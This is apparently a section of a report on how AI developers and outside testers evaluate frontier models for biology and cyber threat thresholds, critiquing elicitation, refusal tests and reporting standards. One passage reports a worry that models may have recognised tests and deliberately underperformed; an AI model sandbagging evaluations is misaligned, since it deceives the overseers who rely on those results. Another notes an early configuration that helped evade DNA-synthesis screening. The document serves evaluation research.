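Anthropic argues that the model lacks the capability mainly by listing its weaknesses. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it built on a user's framing instead of challenging it. It sometimes misrepresented published findings, and gave unhedged estimates and impractical laboratory plans. Better prompts and scaffolds reduced these problems somewhat, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". This is useful evidence because it shows that someone tried to close the gaps. But Anthropic also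 writes that getting the most scientific help out of a model remains difficult and error-prone, even for researchers with substantial language model experience.

The version tested may also have made the model look weaker. The participants generally used an earlier snapshot without refusal training, which still occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in this snapshot than in the final model, and says this modestly lowers its confidence.

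The design supports the claim that small panels of experts, using an earlier version without most refusals, did not get help at the level of a world-leading specialist. That claim is narrower than the wording suggests. The design also supports the claim that Mythos 5.1 is about as useful as its predecessor, Mythos 5, since biologists who had tested both rated the new model the same or lower. But any mistake in the judgement of Mythos 5 carries over to Mythos 5.1. The tests don't support claims about other languages or encodings, or about a model fine-tuned for the purpose.

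Anthropic is more cautious in its summary, where it says it holds the judgement "with some uncertainty", than in its detailed conclusion. It also gave Mythos 5.1 the wider biology safeguards it had introduced for Mythos 5, so the model's safety does not depend on the negative conclusion alone.

Two months later Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a new round of exercises. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what higher number would have changed it. He is also not convinced that this method would warn of a sudden jump in what people can do with a model. His complaint is fair, because if a developer never sets the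 number, each new model can pass by being only a modest improvement on the last.

### How this compares with AISI and METR

AISI's success curves for cybersecurity ran up to 50 million tokens, while Anthropic's RNA test allowed one million in its standard condition. Mythos 5.1 beat its standard results on every measure in a longer condition that gave it two million tokens, 24 hours of tool use and eight graded reports from an earlier model. That condition added both the larger budget and the reports, so it isn't clear which helped.

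The institutes' joint cybersecurity test varied its settings one at a time. Anthropic reports few comparisons of this kind for biology. In one, it updated the software for a set of virology questions with images so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and that is probably right for a threshold far below both scores, but differences of this size would be a problem for a model close to the threshold.

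The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers. AISI's studies of token budgets and METR's studies of scaffolds investigate how methods affect scores, and they can present their results as a curve. A system card has to support a decision on whether to release a model, usually on a fixed schedule. Anthropic's card also covers far more subjects, and it includes two sets of general questions in many languages. Results on those questions could show which languages the model reads well and so help testers start choosing languages for the dangerous tasks.

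METR's work can also be directly relevant to a threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress caused by AI. Its recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of its automated research tests, so it did not run those tests for Mythos 5.1 and relied instead on its staff's experience with the model, an index of general capability, and internal measures of research speed. Anthropic left many of those measures out of the public version of its risk report because it considers them sensitive.

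METR's outside testing of Mythos 5.1 was consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its new model, Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz strongly objects to it.

The best estimate of 1.9 is below the threshold of 2, but the range extends to 3, so it does not rule out a value of 2 or more. If a developer treated this threshold as testers should treat a success rate, it would claim that the capability is absent only when the top of the range was below 2. Anthropic may have a defence, because METR's figure and Anthropic's own measures may not measure the same thing, and Anthropic requires the acceleration to be sustained. Outsiders can't settle the question without seeing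 the redacted measures.

### When developers stop claiming absence

Anthropic no longer tries to show that its best models lack the capability to help with weapons that already exist. Its CB-1 threshold for this capability is significant help for people with basic technical training. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on the virology questions with images, where experts average 0.22. Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, and applies the matching safeguards anyway. Once those safeguards are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has passed the threshold.

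This is a sensible use of limited effort, but the public learns less about what the model can do without its safeguards. That matters if somebody steals the weights or finds a reliable way past the filters.

OpenAI made a similar move with Astra in August 2026. After a few days of internal tests, together with expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". OpenAI defines the Critical threshold by two conditions, either of which is enough:

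- The model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, without human help.
- The model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

To claim that a model is below this threshold, OpenAI would need evidence that it meets neither condition. The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how new a strategy has to be, so testers would have to decide that first. Failed attacks alone could not rule out the second condition, however many there were, because a single impressive attack could meet it.

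By November, OpenAI had moved from doubt to finding that two later models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). It also found that Astra, but not Sol, meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Developers therefore still claim that a capability is absent mainly for the weaker model in a pair, or for the higher of two thresholds, as with Anthropic's CB-2.

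In biology, the same two models did slightly worse than earlier ones on the tests for OpenAI's High level and slightly better on those for its Critical level. Mowshowitz worries that the models may have recognised the tests or deliberately underperformed. He doubts that they deserve the Critical rating in biology, but he isn't confident of this.

### Tests of refusal

Developers often report more about a model's refusals in different languages than about its capabilities in them. The model cards of xAI, which makes the Grok models, report tests of whether a model declines harmful requests in several languages. Like the institutes' ten-language test, these tests measure the safeguard rather than the capability.

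A recent outside test shows how independent a model's capability and its refusals can be. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, compared several configurations of the same underlying model. One had every biological safeguard removed, others lacked only the separate filters that check requests and answers, and others had the full safeguards that customers would get. This let SecureBio test capability and refusal separately.

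An early configuration without the filters rarely refused requests for help getting around the screening that DNA synthesis companies use. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated configuration that refused every such request in the test. The configurations with full safeguards had refused throughout. Someone who looked only at the share of harmful answers would have seen a large change within about two weeks, but SecureBio found no matching change in what the model could do. Its biology results were mixed compared with earlier models, without a clear jump.

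A low refusal rate also doesn't show whether a model has the capability. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol's replies to the other 34% of high-risk prompts might have contained expert guidance or confident mistakes, and a refusal test doesn't distinguish the two.

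### What outsiders ask developers to report

Anthropic's compliance framework is meant to satisfy several sets of rules, and the company lists the EU's code of practice among them. The code requires elicitation to match what potential misusers could do. Anthropic's expert panels had search tools and a version of the model with most refusals removed, so they probably elicited more than a lone misuser could. A state that stole the weights could elicit still more by fine-tuning the model, and Anthropic reports no attempt to imitate that in its biology tests.

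STREAM, a standard that researchers proposed in 2025 for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, is more specific. Under it, developers should state which results would rule a capability in or out, which version of the model they tested, how they elicited its performance, how many runs they made and how uncertain the scores are. Anthropic reports much of this for its automated tests, including token budgets, numbers of attempts and the score it would consider notable. It gives no such number for the CB-2 decision as a whole, an omission Mowshowitz complains about.

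The chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separate the evaluations that OpenAI used to assess a threshold from "additional informational assessments". Readers can then check whether the tests behind a decision are strong enough, instead of being reassured by the total number of tests in the document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by a hypothetical developer, covers more than the tests, with separate standards for the evaluators' qualifications and resources.

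Kaur's demand for q₁, the rate at which a procedure finds the capability in a model that has it, is the hardest to meet. For CB-2 there may be no model known to have the capability, but a developer could put a world-leading specialist behind the same chat window and see how often the reviewers gave a 4. If the specialist got a 4 in only half the sessions and an ordinary model got one in 5%, three sessions without a 4 would lower the odds that the tested model has the capability by a factor of about seven. Without this control, q₁ is unknown and the factor could be close to one.

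Developers sometimes disclose that a test detects a capability poorly. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 fully succeeded on only one of ten targets in SecureBio's DNA-screening test, but says the automatic scoring may reject some valid approaches and accept designs that would not work. Anthropic plans to drop the test from future cards. In Kaur's formula, rejecting valid answers lowers q₁ and accepting bad ones raises q₀, so a low score on such a test is weak evidence of inability.

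### Why coverage stays narrow

Developers test so few channels partly because of the computing cost. Anthropic's virus-shell test allowed up to 24 hours on one GPU for each of eight attempts in each of five conditions, or up to 960 GPU-hours per model. Testing in ten languages would take up to 9,600 GPU-hours. A company that trains frontier models could afford that for one test, but a card contains dozens of tests, and each new encoding or modality would multiply the total again.

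Tests that need people are harder to expand. Repeating the 16-hour exercise in Korean would take biologists and graders who are fluent in Korean, and such people are scarce. Anthropic sometimes omits its most laborious studies for models that don't advance the frontier, because it considers those studies unlikely to change its assessment. Outside testers also have little time. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, delivered its first findings on 30 October and submitted its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. It received the updated configurations only a week before submitting that final report.

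Some of the best test items are also inherently scarce. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test called Bio-Probe, in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have learned the answers from published papers. But 21 results are a small sample, and results from the same laboratory may be similar, in which case the test provides less evidence than 21 independent trials would.

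Other items are too dangerous to use or to publish. For a test of laboratory automation, OpenAI's contractor had the model modify three harmless organisms in a simulation. This keeps the test safe, but the developer must then argue that the result would carry over to dangerous organisms and real equipment. If a developer published its hazardous questions so that others could check the wording, translate them or try them in another channel, it would also give them to attackers and add them to the training data of later models. Outside testers with access to the items and to a version of the model without safeguards can do some of that checking in private, though readers then have to trust the testers' account of what they tried.
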